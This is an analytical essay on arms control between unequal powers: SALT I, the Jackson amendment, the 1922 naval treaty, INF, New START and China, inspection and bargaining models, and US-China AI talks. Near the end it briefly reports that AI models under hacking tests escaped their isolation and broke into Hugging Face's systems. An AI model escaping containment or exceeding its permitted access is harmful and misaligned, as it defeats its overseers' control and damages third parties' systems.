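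Kissinger gives the same reason for Brezhnev's decision and adds that Moscow needed a summit to balance the one in Beijing. China does not appear in the CIA's declassified text, but this does not disprove Kissinger's point, since the analysts were explaining a struggle inside the Soviet leadership and not every motive behind its policy. Radchenko's archival work supports Kissinger on China, and he too thinks that Brezhnev "went out on a limb" to receive Nixon while the Vietnam War continued. The German treaties are the best-documented reason for the timing of the decision, while China is more persuasive as a reason for wanting the summit at all.

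Trade probably helped, though there is little evidence that it was decisive. In late July 1971, while the summit was still unsettled, Nixon's staff were preparing a decision on which American companies could take part in a Soviet industrial project that included a foundry. Nixon and his press secretary discussed the meeting with Patolichev immediately afterwards, and the Nixon Library's *Tape Subject Log* lists trade, farm products, industrial goods and the blockade among the subjects of their conversation. The Soviet Union made its very large purchases of American grain in the summer of 1972, after the summit. Brezhnev could hope for such benefits in May, but he had been looking mainly to western Europe for trade.

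Cancelling the summit would probably have postponed the agreements well beyond May 1972, because the leaders had to settle the last disputes. Kissinger had told Dobrynin in January 1971 that the election would leave little room for major agreements in 1972. A cancellation might not have ended the arms talks, which had continued after the US invasion of Cambodia in 1970.

On 19 May Brezhnev had the Central Committee endorse his policy at a meeting with carefully chosen speakers. Two days later the government announced the demotion of Petro Shelest, the Ukrainian party leader and his most outspoken critic. The CIA believed that Brezhnev had needed the support of Marshal Grechko and of Mikhail Suslov, the party's chief ideologist, and was now indebted to both.

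The Indian journalist Girilal Jain, in *Mr Nixon's Mission to Moscow*, found it remarkable that Nixon's visit was taking place at all, and recalled that Khrushchev had broken up the 1960 Paris summit over a single spy plane. At that time Khrushchev had no arms agreement close to signature, no treaty waiting for a vote in Bonn, and few missiles that could reach the United States.

Nixon landed in Moscow on 22 May. Dawn's *US-Soviet talks begin* (2022), which reprints a report from that day, describes the chilliest reception any visiting head of state had received there, with no 21-gun salute and no fighter escort. But Brezhnev met him for nearly two hours that evening.

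## The Senate and the demand for equal numbers, 1972–1974

Nixon signed two documents in Moscow, the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement. The treaty needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. On 10 June 1972 the State Department recommended that Congress approve the Interim Agreement by joint resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each house. It reasoned that the agreement was limited in scope and time and would stand only until the two countries had negotiated a fuller treaty.

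The treaty passed easily. According to the U.S. Army, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee unanimously approved both agreements on 21 July, and the full Senate approved the treaty on 3 August. James Buckley of New York and James Allen of Alabama opposed it as "immoral" because it gave up a defence the United States could have had. The Senate had divided evenly over Safeguard three years earlier, but the treaty let the United States keep the site it was building and held the Soviet Union to the same limits.

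The Interim Agreement took until the end of September.

| Date in 1972 | House of Congress | Decision | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August | Senate | Consent to the ABM Treaty | 88 | 2 |
| 18 August | House of Representatives | Pass the joint resolution on the Interim Agreement | 330 | 7 |
| 14 September | Senate | Add Jackson's amendment to the resolution | 56 | 35 |
| 25 September | House of Representatives | Accept the Senate's version | 308 | 4 |

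Both House totals are from Voteview, which lists the August and September roll calls separately. Nixon signed the resolution on 30 September, and the agreement came into force on 3 October, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Hardly anyone in Congress wanted to reject the agreement, but members disagreed over what the United States should accept in the next one.

### Jackson's objection

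Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, was a liberal on domestic policy who supported large defence budgets and missile defence. On 26 May, the day of the signing, Haig cabled Kissinger in Moscow that the groups he had briefed were generally supportive and that Jackson was the real problem. Jackson had already predicted in a statement that the agreements would lead to "an accelerated technological arms race".

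Jackson's main complaint was about throw-weight, the payload that a missile can send towards its targets. By his count the agreement froze the United States at a disadvantage of four to one. The United States had more warheads, but the agreement left the Soviet Union free to fit MIRVs to its larger missiles. He therefore thought the American lead in warheads was temporary, while the agreement protected the Soviet lead in throw-weight. He also complained that the agreement barred the United States from adding submarines but let the Soviet Union build until it had more.

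Kissinger replied to Haig point by point in *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. He wrote that the agreement "stops nothing on our side that we had planned". Without it the Soviet lead in missiles and submarines would have kept growing. He asked whether Jackson had any programme that had a chance of passing Congress and would have changed the numbers in the next five years. Officials defending the agreement also pointed to what it did not limit, including American bombers, more advanced missile technology and the American lead in warheads. Haig put that lead at about 5,900 to 3,700 in his letter to Reagan that June.

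Jackson had no good answer to this argument as it applied to the five years of the freeze, but Kissinger was less convincing about what would happen afterwards. He relied on an American warning to Moscow not to replace the SS-11 with a much larger missile, and the warning did not stop the Soviets from building the SS-19. He also called a ban on MIRVs "unobtainable", although Nixon had refused to let Smith propose one in 1969, when a ban had its best chance.

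Michael Krepon argues in Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009) that the administration made matters worse by overselling the agreements. Rogers told Congress that they had put a brake on the Soviet build-up, and Laird spoke of moving closer to a world in which peace was a universal practice. But in his cable, Kissinger had described the freeze as a chance "to gear up for a major new program". Senator Muskie, who had opposed Safeguard, objected to the new weapons. According to the Congressional Record, he had hoped that both countries would suspend offensive systems such as MIRV once the treaty had removed most of the reason for them.

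### The amendment

On 3 August Jackson proposed his own version of the resolution. It endorsed numerical equality in offensive weapons in any later treaty and warned that Soviet steps that endangered American forces, even steps the agreement permitted, could be grounds for abandoning it.

Dobrynin protested to Kissinger over lunch a few days later. According to the State Department's record, he asked how the Americans would feel if Moscow attached reservations to a document that Brezhnev and Nixon had signed together. Kissinger replied that the White House was neutral. Dobrynin said nobody in Moscow would believe that Hugh Scott, the Senate Republican leader, had put his name to a resolution the White House did not support. He had reason to doubt Kissinger's claim, since the *New York Times* had reported that the White House apparently backed Jackson. Sonnenfeldt advised Kissinger to say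 that "we did not put Jackson up to the resolution" and that the administration was trying to soften the language.

On 11 August Mike Mansfield, the majority leader, told senators there was "a great deal of confusion" about the question and entered in the record a Baltimore *Sun* editorial headed "Sugaring SALT" (Congressional Record). The final amendment urged the president to seek a treaty that would not leave the United States with "levels of intercontinental strategic forces inferior to" those allowed to the Soviet Union. Krepon dates the vote to 11 September, but the roll call in Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824* (1972) is dated 14 September.

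The amendment did not bind the president, but he could not easily ignore it, because 56 senators had now told him what they expected of the next treaty and 34 were enough to defeat it.

It was less clear what the senators expected. On 3 August Jackson asked for equal numbers of land-based and sea-based missiles for the two countries. On 11 August he asked for equal numbers of launchers, taking account of throw-weight (the payload a missile can carry), and on 7 September he included bombers. The agreement's ceilings left the United States about 650 launchers behind if only missiles were counted, and about 300 behind if bombers were included. If throw-weight also had to be equal, the Soviet Union would have had to scrap many of its largest missiles, or the United States would have had to build a new generation of its own.

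In the resolution, *Public Law 92-448* (1972), Congress also reminded Moscow of the declaration of principles that Nixon and Brezhnev had signed on 29 May, quoting its reference to "the principle of equality". In the declaration, the phrase referred to each country's security interests and did not require equal numbers of weapons, but Jackson's clause gave it a numerical meaning.

At the signing ceremony Nixon said he had wanted Congress to reach its conclusion "independently of the Executive" (Nixon (1972), in *Remarks on Signing a Joint Resolution Approving the Interim Agreement*). But on 18 September he had talked with Jackson for nine minutes, and the Nixon Library's log of the conversation lists the Interim Agreement, the House of Representatives, the Senate's conferees and "possible administration actions" among the topics. The log gives only topics, but they suggest that the two men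 discussed how to get the Senate's version through the House.

### New people at ACDA

Raymond Garthoff, who had served on the SALT delegation, described a bargain between Nixon and Jackson in a passage of his memoir quoted in a blog post, *cleaning house* (2010). By his account, the two men talked privately in the White House Rose Garden. Nixon accepted a version of the amendment and agreed to replace the delegation. In return, Jackson would support the agreements and the Trident submarine, which he had threatened to kill. Jackson's state also got a Trident base that the Navy had wanted to put in California.

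Garthoff lost his job in the changes, so he was not a neutral witness, and the blogger who searched Nixon's papers found little about the deal. The tapes offer some support for his account. On the morning of 30 September, the day Nixon signed the resolution, he and Kissinger met Jackson in the Oval Office. The Nixon Library's log of the meeting lists ACDA, Garthoff, "possible firing", its timing and the coming election. Another log, at the Miller Center, lists Jackson's recommendations on ACDA along with cuts to its staff and budget and a new chief negotiator.

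Smith attended the opening of SALT II, the second round of talks, in Geneva in November 1972 and then resigned. His term as director ended on 4 January 1973, according to the official list *Director of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*. Nixon put U. Alexis Johnson, a career diplomat, in charge of the negotiations instead of the agency's next director. He let Jackson choose the Joint Chiefs' representative on the delegation, Lieutenant General Edward Rowny, which the OSD Historical Office calls an unusual privilege.

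Luther Carter (1973) reported in *Arms Control Agency*, published in *Science*, that the agency's budget had fallen from $10 million to $6.6 million and that its money for outside research was to drop by three-quarters. The White House accepted the resignation of Spurgeon Keeny, who had worked on arms control under four administrations, and asked all 15 members of McCloy's advisory committee to resign. William Foster, the agency's first director, said he was "horrified" and thought that someone was trying to abolish it indirectly.

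Jackson believed that ACDA had a bureaucratic interest in reaching agreements and should not negotiate them. The White House consulted him before nominating a new director, Fred Iklé, a strategist from the RAND Corporation who doubted that deterrence could last indefinitely. Iklé took office in July 1973, according to the Office of the Historian. Krepon writes in *ACDA* that a lasting split inside the agency between enthusiasts for arms control and its opponents began with these appointments.

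Jackson's influence is hard to separate from Nixon's own wishes. Nixon and Kissinger had distrusted Smith's agency for years, and the second administration was replacing officials across the government. The journalist Marquis Childs, in a column that Muskie read into the record (Muskie (1973), in *Arms Control*), found the dismantling of ACDA "mysterious" so soon after the president's success in Moscow. Jackson's demands at least gave Nixon a political reason to do what he was already inclined to do. The changes removed many of the staff who had argued for limits on MIRVs, at about the time Kissinger was coming to share their view.

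### Choosing an equal number

American officials' starting position in SALT II matched Jackson's amendment. Each country would have the same total of ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers, and could mix them as it liked. The OSD Historical Office describes three ceilings for that total that the Verification Panel considered in 1972, when the panel put American forces at 2,200 launchers and bombers and Soviet forces at 2,500. The last row of the table adds the ceiling that the two governments chose in 1974, measured against the same forces.

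| Equal ceiling | United States | Soviet Union | Drawback for Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,200 | No change | Cut 300 | Kissinger doubted that Moscow would make a "unilateral" concession |
| 2,500 | Could add 300 | No change | Congress might not pay for the additions |
| About 1,500 | Cut about 700 | Cut about 1,000 | Officials had not studied it enough to propose it |
| 2,400 (agreed in 1974) | Could add 200 | Cut 100 | It left total payload unlimited |

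The choice was the same for payload, but harder. A ceiling at the Soviet level would be easy to negotiate but, Kissinger thought, "of doubtful strategic value", while one at the American level would require the Soviet Union to give up the SS-9 and its replacement, then in development.

Kissinger came to prefer a deal that gave each side a different advantage. On 30 August 1974, over breakfast at the Pentagon, he asked Schlesinger whether the United States could allow the Soviet Union more launchers in return for an American lead in MIRVed missiles. Schlesinger said that "MIRV's are a lot of crap" without accuracy and payload, and pointed out that Poseidon could not destroy a Soviet silo. He wanted "essential equivalence", meaning roughly equal throw-weight.

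Others in Washington thought the silos were in much less danger. Kissinger's staff argued that American submarines would preserve stability even if Soviet missiles could theoretically destroy every Minuteman. The Joint Chiefs judged such an attack "extremely difficult, if not impossible", and the Air Force thought the warnings were grossly exaggerated. The Air Force had some interest in defending the Minuteman, which it operated, but the Chiefs had been quick to find dangers in earlier proposals.

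Jackson had gone further than Schlesinger. In January 1974 he wrote to Nixon proposing that each side cut to 1,760 launchers, with new American programmes if Moscow refused. In a note to Nixon, included in *Letter From President Nixon to Senator Henry Jackson*, Kissinger advised that this would make the Soviet Union give up more than twice as many launchers as the United States, would not really restrain Soviet MIRVs and would probably cause the talks to collapse. Nixon replied to Jackson that he welcomed the idea of equivalence at lower levels but would until then keep the American lead in quality, which had justified unequal numbers in 1972.

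Nixon resigned that August, and his successor, Gerald Ford, met Brezhnev near Vladivostok on 23 and 24 November. Kissinger had gone to Moscow in October to prepare for the meeting, and had left open whether the ceilings should be equal or should give the Soviet Union more launchers and the United States more MIRVed missiles. Ford and Brezhnev chose equal ceilings of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers for each country, of which 1,320 could be launchers for MIRVed missiles. Brezhnev stopped insisting that the total include American aircraft based near the Soviet Union, and Ford gave up his demand for cuts in the heaviest Soviet ICBMs.

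### Whether equality made agreement harder

The case against Jackson's standard is that the two forces were made up differently, so an agreement that traded one advantage for another could have left both roughly as they were. Under an equal ceiling, either one country had to scrap weapons or the other had to gain the right to build more, and a high ceiling was the easiest to agree on. Krepon also thinks Jackson designed the amendment partly as a trap. Hardly any senator wanted to vote for inferiority, and once the amendment had passed, Jackson could decide how far a president had fallen short of it.

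Jackson's defenders could reply that a country can accept fewer launchers during a five-year freeze if its better technology makes up the difference, but that a lasting treaty's ceilings would remain after the technology had spread and the American lead had gone. Jackson told the Senate that over the long run "there is no substitute for equal numbers of launchers", provided that the numbers allowed for payload. The amendment was also supposed to strengthen American negotiators, who could tell Moscow that the Senate would reject anything less than equality.

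The Vladivostok accord supports part of this reply. The Soviet government accepted equal totals two years after SALT II began, so the demand had not made agreement impossible, and the next president had a formula he could explain in a sentence. But the equal limits were high. The ceiling of 2,400 was above the existing American force, and the limit of 1,320 on MIRVed missiles constrained the Soviet Union very little, since it had only begun to deploy them. The payload gap, Jackson's first complaint in May 1972, remained.

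Rough parity had been enough for the Interim Agreement because a few officials could weigh bombers against silos and decide that the balance was acceptable. Senators, however, had to defend the result to voters. The amendment did not prevent the unequal freeze, which nearly every senator supported, but it meant that the next president would need equal numbers as well as a balance his advisers judged acceptable. Although the SALT II treaty that President Jimmy Carter signed in 1979 set equal ceilings, Jackson judged that it fell far short of his standard.

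## Limits between unequal powers, before and after 1972

Two treaties are some evidence against Jackson's claim that a lasting treaty needs equal numbers. In 1922 Japan signed a naval treaty that allowed it three-fifths of the American tonnage, and in 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. China's refusal to negotiate limits while its nuclear arsenal is about a sixth the size of the American one supports his claim. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces set equal limits, but it lapsed in February 2026.

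### The naval ratio of 1922

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The treaty text kept by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1924) caps total replacement tonnage at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. A U.S. Navy history page gives 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan, which is the same 5:5:3 ratio.

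The Washington treaty slightly improved Japan's naval position relative to the United States. An online encyclopedia article, *Washington Naval Treaty*, puts Japan's capital ships at 55 per cent of the American total when the talks began, and its economy at 18 per cent. In an unrestricted race, the difference in economic size would have mattered more. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, saw that the Americans would have to shrink their fleet in return for limits on his own. His chief naval aide also started from American industrial power, but concluded that Japan must prepare as thoroughly as possible for an inevitable war.

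To get Japan to accept the lower ratio, the United States gave up the right to fortify Guam, which its navy had planned to turn into a forward base, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military-history website. Without that base, American ships would have had to fight about 3,000 miles from Pearl Harbor. Japan's smaller fleet would have been close to its own ports and might have faced only part of the American fleet.

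The unequal limits did not last. In 1934 Japan demanded equality with Britain and the United States. They refused, and in December Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. This gives some support to Jackson's doubts about unequal numbers in a lasting treaty.

### Unequal cuts in 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty covered land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to destroy all they had and never build more. They eliminated 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet and 846 American by the Federation of American Scientists' count. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* describes the treaty as the first in which the superpowers reduced their nuclear arsenals.

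The Soviet Union accepted these terms partly because of where the missiles were. The American Pershing II had a range of 1,100 miles and was based in southern West Germany, according to the Los Angeles Times' 1987 report *The Washington Summit*, so it could hit the western Soviet Union within minutes. The Soviet missiles threatened American allies in Europe and Asia but could not reach most of the United States. Moscow gave up more weapons but removed a threat to its own territory, while Washington mainly removed a threat to its allies.

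The unequal cuts in the INF Treaty are weaker evidence than they appear against the view that limits required parity. The Soviet Union, which was ahead in the missiles the treaty covered, gave up more of them, but both countries ended with none. Both also kept thousands of warheads on strategic forces of roughly equal size, which the treaty did not limit, so the larger cut did not endanger the Soviet ability to retaliate. The treaty shows that a country that is ahead may accept deeper cuts than its rival, but it is little evidence of whether a country that is behind will accept permanent inferiority.

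### New START and China's refusal

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, though both governments said they still observed the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same, while President Donald Trump wanted a new treaty that included China.

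The United States argued that equality with Russia was no longer enough. "A bilateral treaty with only one nuclear power is simply inappropriate in 2026," said Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control (Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026). He also objected that the treaty left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. Russian officials answered that any wider treaty should cover Britain and France. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, names the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's build-up as the main obstacles to an extension, and doubts that the Cold War model can be adapted to three large nuclear powers.

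Parity is harder to define among three countries. If the United States wanted as many warheads as Russia and China together, and Russia wanted as many as the United States and China together, no numbers could satisfy both unless China had none. Equal ceilings for all three avoid this problem, but two of the countries might then each worry that the other two would act together.

Chu, Woo and Pang reported for Reuters that in February 2026 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China would not join disarmament negotiations at this stage because its forces were "not on the same level" as those of the United States and Russia. A Chinese envoy said three-way talks would not be "fair, reasonable or realistic", according to *US says China massively expanded nuclear arsenal* in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The same report gives an American estimate that China will have the material for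 more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

*Kontrola zbrojeń po New START* ("Arms control after New START"), published on the Polish defence website Portal Obronny, puts current stockpiles at about 600 Chinese warheads, 3,700 American and 4,400 Russian. It points out that a freeze would preserve this ratio. The Soviet Union had the same objection to Johnson's proposal in 1964. It then had 17 per cent as many strategic warheads as the United States, and China's stockpile is now equal to about 16 per cent of the American one. Moscow agreed to talk in 1968, when it had 31 per cent. China would reach 27 per cent if it had 1,000 warheads in 2030 and the American stockpile had not changed. The counts do not measure quite the same thing, and one earlier case cannot show at what point a government will negotiate.

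Chinese officials ask the countries with the largest arsenals to reduce them, and do not say that they want to match the United States. In October 2026 China's disarmament ambassador told a United Nations committee that the state with the largest arsenal should make "drastic and substantive reductions", according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026). Trump said the next month that the Chinese wanted the United States to cut 2,000 weapons before China would stop building. That cut would still leave the United States with about 1,700 warheads, nearly three times China's present number.

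Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no limits and no timetable. Xi repeated that nuclear weapons should eventually be abolished. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), he left out the usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. China's position may have softened, or the statement may just have been shorter. Daryl Kimball, who runs the association, calls the summit a missed opportunity in its *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). He notes that five governments, including these three, have discussed nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

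*From declaration to feasibility*, a paper from the European research institute ECFR, considers a limit that might suit China before it catches up with the United States and Russia. All three could promise to keep no more than 700 missiles and bombers ready for use, the old New START limit. The arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks China is unlikely to pass that number even if it loads every launcher it has. The ceiling would be the same for all three but would leave China room to grow, so it would do little to ease the concern about Chinese growth that makes Washington want China in a treaty. ECFR also warns that the limit could be unstable without formal verification.

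### When inspection helps the attacker

Inequality is only one obstacle to arms control, and Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that it is not the main one. They reason that an arms race wastes money that the rivals could divide between them, so if each could watch the other closely enough, both would gain by agreeing on the result the race would have produced and saving the cost. They think such agreements are rare because inspection can expose a country to attack, as Soviet leaders feared in 1946.

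Their model has one country that may arm in secret and another that monitors it. A deal that relies only on the monitoring country's own satellites and spies can work if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. A secret programme costs *k* in each period and succeeds with probability λ, and success is worth *G* more to the cheater than being caught and punished. On the left, *S* is the value the deal creates by avoiding a race, which is the most the other country can offer as a reward for compliance. The cheater loses this reward if the programme succeeds, since everyone then sees the new weapons, or if it fails but the other country detects it, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts the future.

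Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.1, *S* is 5 and *k* is 0.5, and ignore the discount. The deal holds if the monitoring country would detect at least 22 per cent of failed attempts when success is worth 20, or at least 67 per cent when it is worth 40. Weapons that shift the balance quickly therefore need much closer monitoring.

Inspections can make cheating easier to detect, but what inspectors learn may also help their country in a war or an arms race. Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If no level of inspection meets both requirements, the countries will not sign. The trade-off is mild when the weapons are large and easy to tell from civilian goods, and when the inspected sites hold few other secrets. Without the trade-off, a deal is always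 possible in their model, however tempting it is to cheat, because inspectors could look everywhere.

The 1922 naval treaty needed no inspectors. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear about any new one through spies or the press. Limits on armies and aircraft did need inspectors, since governments could quickly turn conscripts into soldiers and commercial factories to military work. Britain refused inspections because they would have shown how low its stocks of munitions had fallen. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this "the bareness of the cupboard". Inspections were more dangerous for Iraq in the 1990s. It had ended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but the office that had hidden them also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. He therefore obstructed the inspections that might have cleared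 him.

Coe and Vaynman compare two attempts to negotiate the INF treaty. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors at its own factories on those terms. Later the negotiators limited permanent monitoring to one missile factory in each country, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet political leaders had by then concluded that their generals resisted inspection largely to hide waste and incompetence. According to the Federation of American Scientists, by June 1994 the Americans had carried out 749 inspections at sites in the former Soviet Union, and the other side had carried out 554 at American sites.

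Coe and Vaynman's account of 1964 is less convincing. They argue that SALT I succeeded where Johnson's freeze had failed because satellites had improved. But satellites could already count silos in 1964, and Moscow would probably have refused a freeze on silos alone while it was so far behind.

The races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This makes their cases important, but it doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. The trade-off helps explain China's caution. According to Portal Obronny, China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so its small force must be able to survive an attack, and it relies on secrecy to protect that force, as the Soviet Union did in the 1950s. Inequality can therefore make inspection harder to accept, even if both governments would be content with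 unequal numbers.

### How much inequality a bargain can bear

In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) notes that much of the discussion of arms control is about how to prove compliance without inviting espionage. The model below addresses a separate question, whether unequal rivals could find terms that both prefer to an arms race. It is original and much simpler than Coe and Vaynman's.

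Suppose a leader and a follower compete for a prize worth 1. The race ruins both of them with probability *c*. If it does not, the leader wins the whole prize with probability *p* and the follower wins it otherwise. Racing is then worth (1 − *c*)*p* to the leader and (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*) to the follower. A deal would give the leader a share *s* of the prize and the follower the rest. The leader accepts if *s* is at least (1 − *c*)*p*. The follower accepts if 1 − *s* is at least (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*). Both therefore prefer the deal when

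(1 − *c*)*p* ≤ *s* ≤ *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*.

The width of this range is *c*, whatever *p* is. The danger of the race creates the room for a bargain, so a leader that is nearly certain to win has as much room as one that is barely ahead, although the follower gets a smaller share.

If a legislature will ratify only equal terms (*s* = 0.5), as Jackson's supporters in the Senate came close to demanding, the deal works only when 0.5 lies inside the range. The table shows how the danger of the arms race affects both kinds of deal.

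| Chance that the race ruins both (*c*) | Leader's acceptable share if it would win 80 per cent of races | Leader's chance of winning (*p*) at which an equal split suits both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.78 to 0.80 | 0.49 to 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 to 0.82 | 0.44 to 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 to 0.88 | 0.17 to 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.90 | Any |

If the race carries little danger, equal terms require near parity. If it is very dangerous, even a strong favourite would settle for half.

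The model assumes that both sides keep the deal, that the deal removes the danger entirely, and that they agree on *p* and *c*. Coe and Vaynman examine the first assumption. The second fails when an agreement leaves other kinds of competition open, as SALT I did with MIRVs, because it then removes only part of the danger. If a chance *d* of ruin remains, the width of the range falls from *c* to (*c* − *d*)/(1 − *d*). For example, if *c* is 0.4 and *d* is 0.2, the width falls from 0.4 to 0.25.

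Rivals often disagree about who would win. If the leader rates its own chances higher than the follower rates them by more than *c*/(1 − *c*), no share is acceptable to both. When *c* is 0.1, a gap of more than about 11 percentage points prevents a deal, but when *c* is 0.4 the gap must exceed about 67 points. After McNamara misjudged Soviet aims in 1965, the two governments could hardly have agreed on how much the American lead was worth.

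If the two powers disagree about the danger, the width of the range is *p* times the leader's estimate of *c* plus (1 − *p*) times the follower's. Suppose the leader would win 80 per cent of races. If the leader puts the chance of ruin at 0.4 and the follower sees no danger, the width is 0.32. If their estimates are reversed, it is 0.08. The leader's estimate counts for more because the leader has more to lose from a race that ends in ruin.

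The share *s* also measures the value of the whole settlement, which the number of ships or missiles may not reflect. The treaty of 1922 gave Japan 37.5 per cent of the combined Japanese and American tonnage, although Japan had about 15 per cent of the two countries' combined economic output. The concession on Guam raised the value of Japan's share further. Negotiators can similarly make equal totals worth more to one side by choosing what to leave out, so a demand for equal numbers is less strict in practice than a demand that *s* be exactly 0.5.

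Finally, the model treats *p* as fixed, but a follower that expects to catch up may prefer to wait. If the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning, the danger is 0.1, and the two sides agree on the midpoint of the range, the follower gets 0.23 of the prize now. If it could catch up in a few years and then bargain for half, it would do better to wait unless the chance of ruin in the meantime exceeds 54 per cent. Japan signed in 1922, when it had little prospect of catching up, while the Soviet Union refused in 1964, when its prospects were good. China's arsenal has tripled since 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times, and American officials expect it to keep growing, which gives Beijing a reason to put off an agreement even if it never intends to match the United States.

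## Whether limits on AI must wait for rough parity, 2023–2026

American companies build the most capable AI systems, and Chinese companies trail them by a disputed distance. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing", a deliberate slowing of work on the most capable systems. An American president who proposed this to Beijing would be in something like Johnson's position in 1964, asking a rival to stop while it was behind.

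### How far behind China is

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI models differ. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7 per cent, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The AI Index also found that leading models from the two countries had traded places at the top of various rankings since early 2025. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, says Chinese models have consistently been nowhere close to catching up on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Qian describes the gap on general tests as a matter of months.

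These findings conflict less than they seem to. How many months a percentage gap represents depends on how fast scores are rising. A gap of 2.7 per cent is less than three months of progress if the best score rises by 1 per cent a month, but about eight months if it rises by a third of 1 per cent. Scores also bunch together near the top of a test. If one model answers 97 questions out of 100 correctly and another answers 94, the gap is about 3 per cent, but the second model makes twice as many mistakes. A Chinese model can also lead one ranking for a few weeks while trailing on the average of many.

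The gap is much wider in chips. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent was defending American restrictions on chip exports, so he had reason to present them as effective. But Qian also thinks that advanced chips and memory are what hold Chinese companies back.

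Many Americans who think China is catching up point to other things, such as electricity, researchers and data. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power is of limited use without the chips to run on it. Some prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Only about 1.1 per cent of web content is in Chinese, so companies in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, text.

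China does better in the use of AI. JPMorgan's analysts, whom Qi quotes, wrote that Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had come close to the best American ones while being free to download and much cheaper to run. The Soviets reached parity at different times in missiles, warheads and survivable forces, and the American lead in AI similarly depends on whether one measures chips, test scores or use.

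### Talks before limits

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments would hold formal discussions on AI. Carnegie Endowment (2023) called this result modest because nobody had explained what form the discussions would take. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes as a mismatch. That year the two governments also agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

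Two years later, the two governments returned to the subject for a practical reason. In July 2026, AI models that the American company OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Christopher LaRoche's point in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if something similar happened between the United States and China, neither government would have an obvious way to assure the other that it had not ordered an attack.

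In September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. American officials proposed a dialogue through which each country could notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security, according to War on the Rocks (2026), an American website on defence and strategy. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Trump and Xi then met at the White House and approved a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The American and Chinese announcements, both reproduced in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. The American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and gives the date of the next exchange as "by November 2026", where the Chinese one has "in November 2026".

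On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working. An investor quoted before the summit asked what counts as an incident and who is at each end of the channel.

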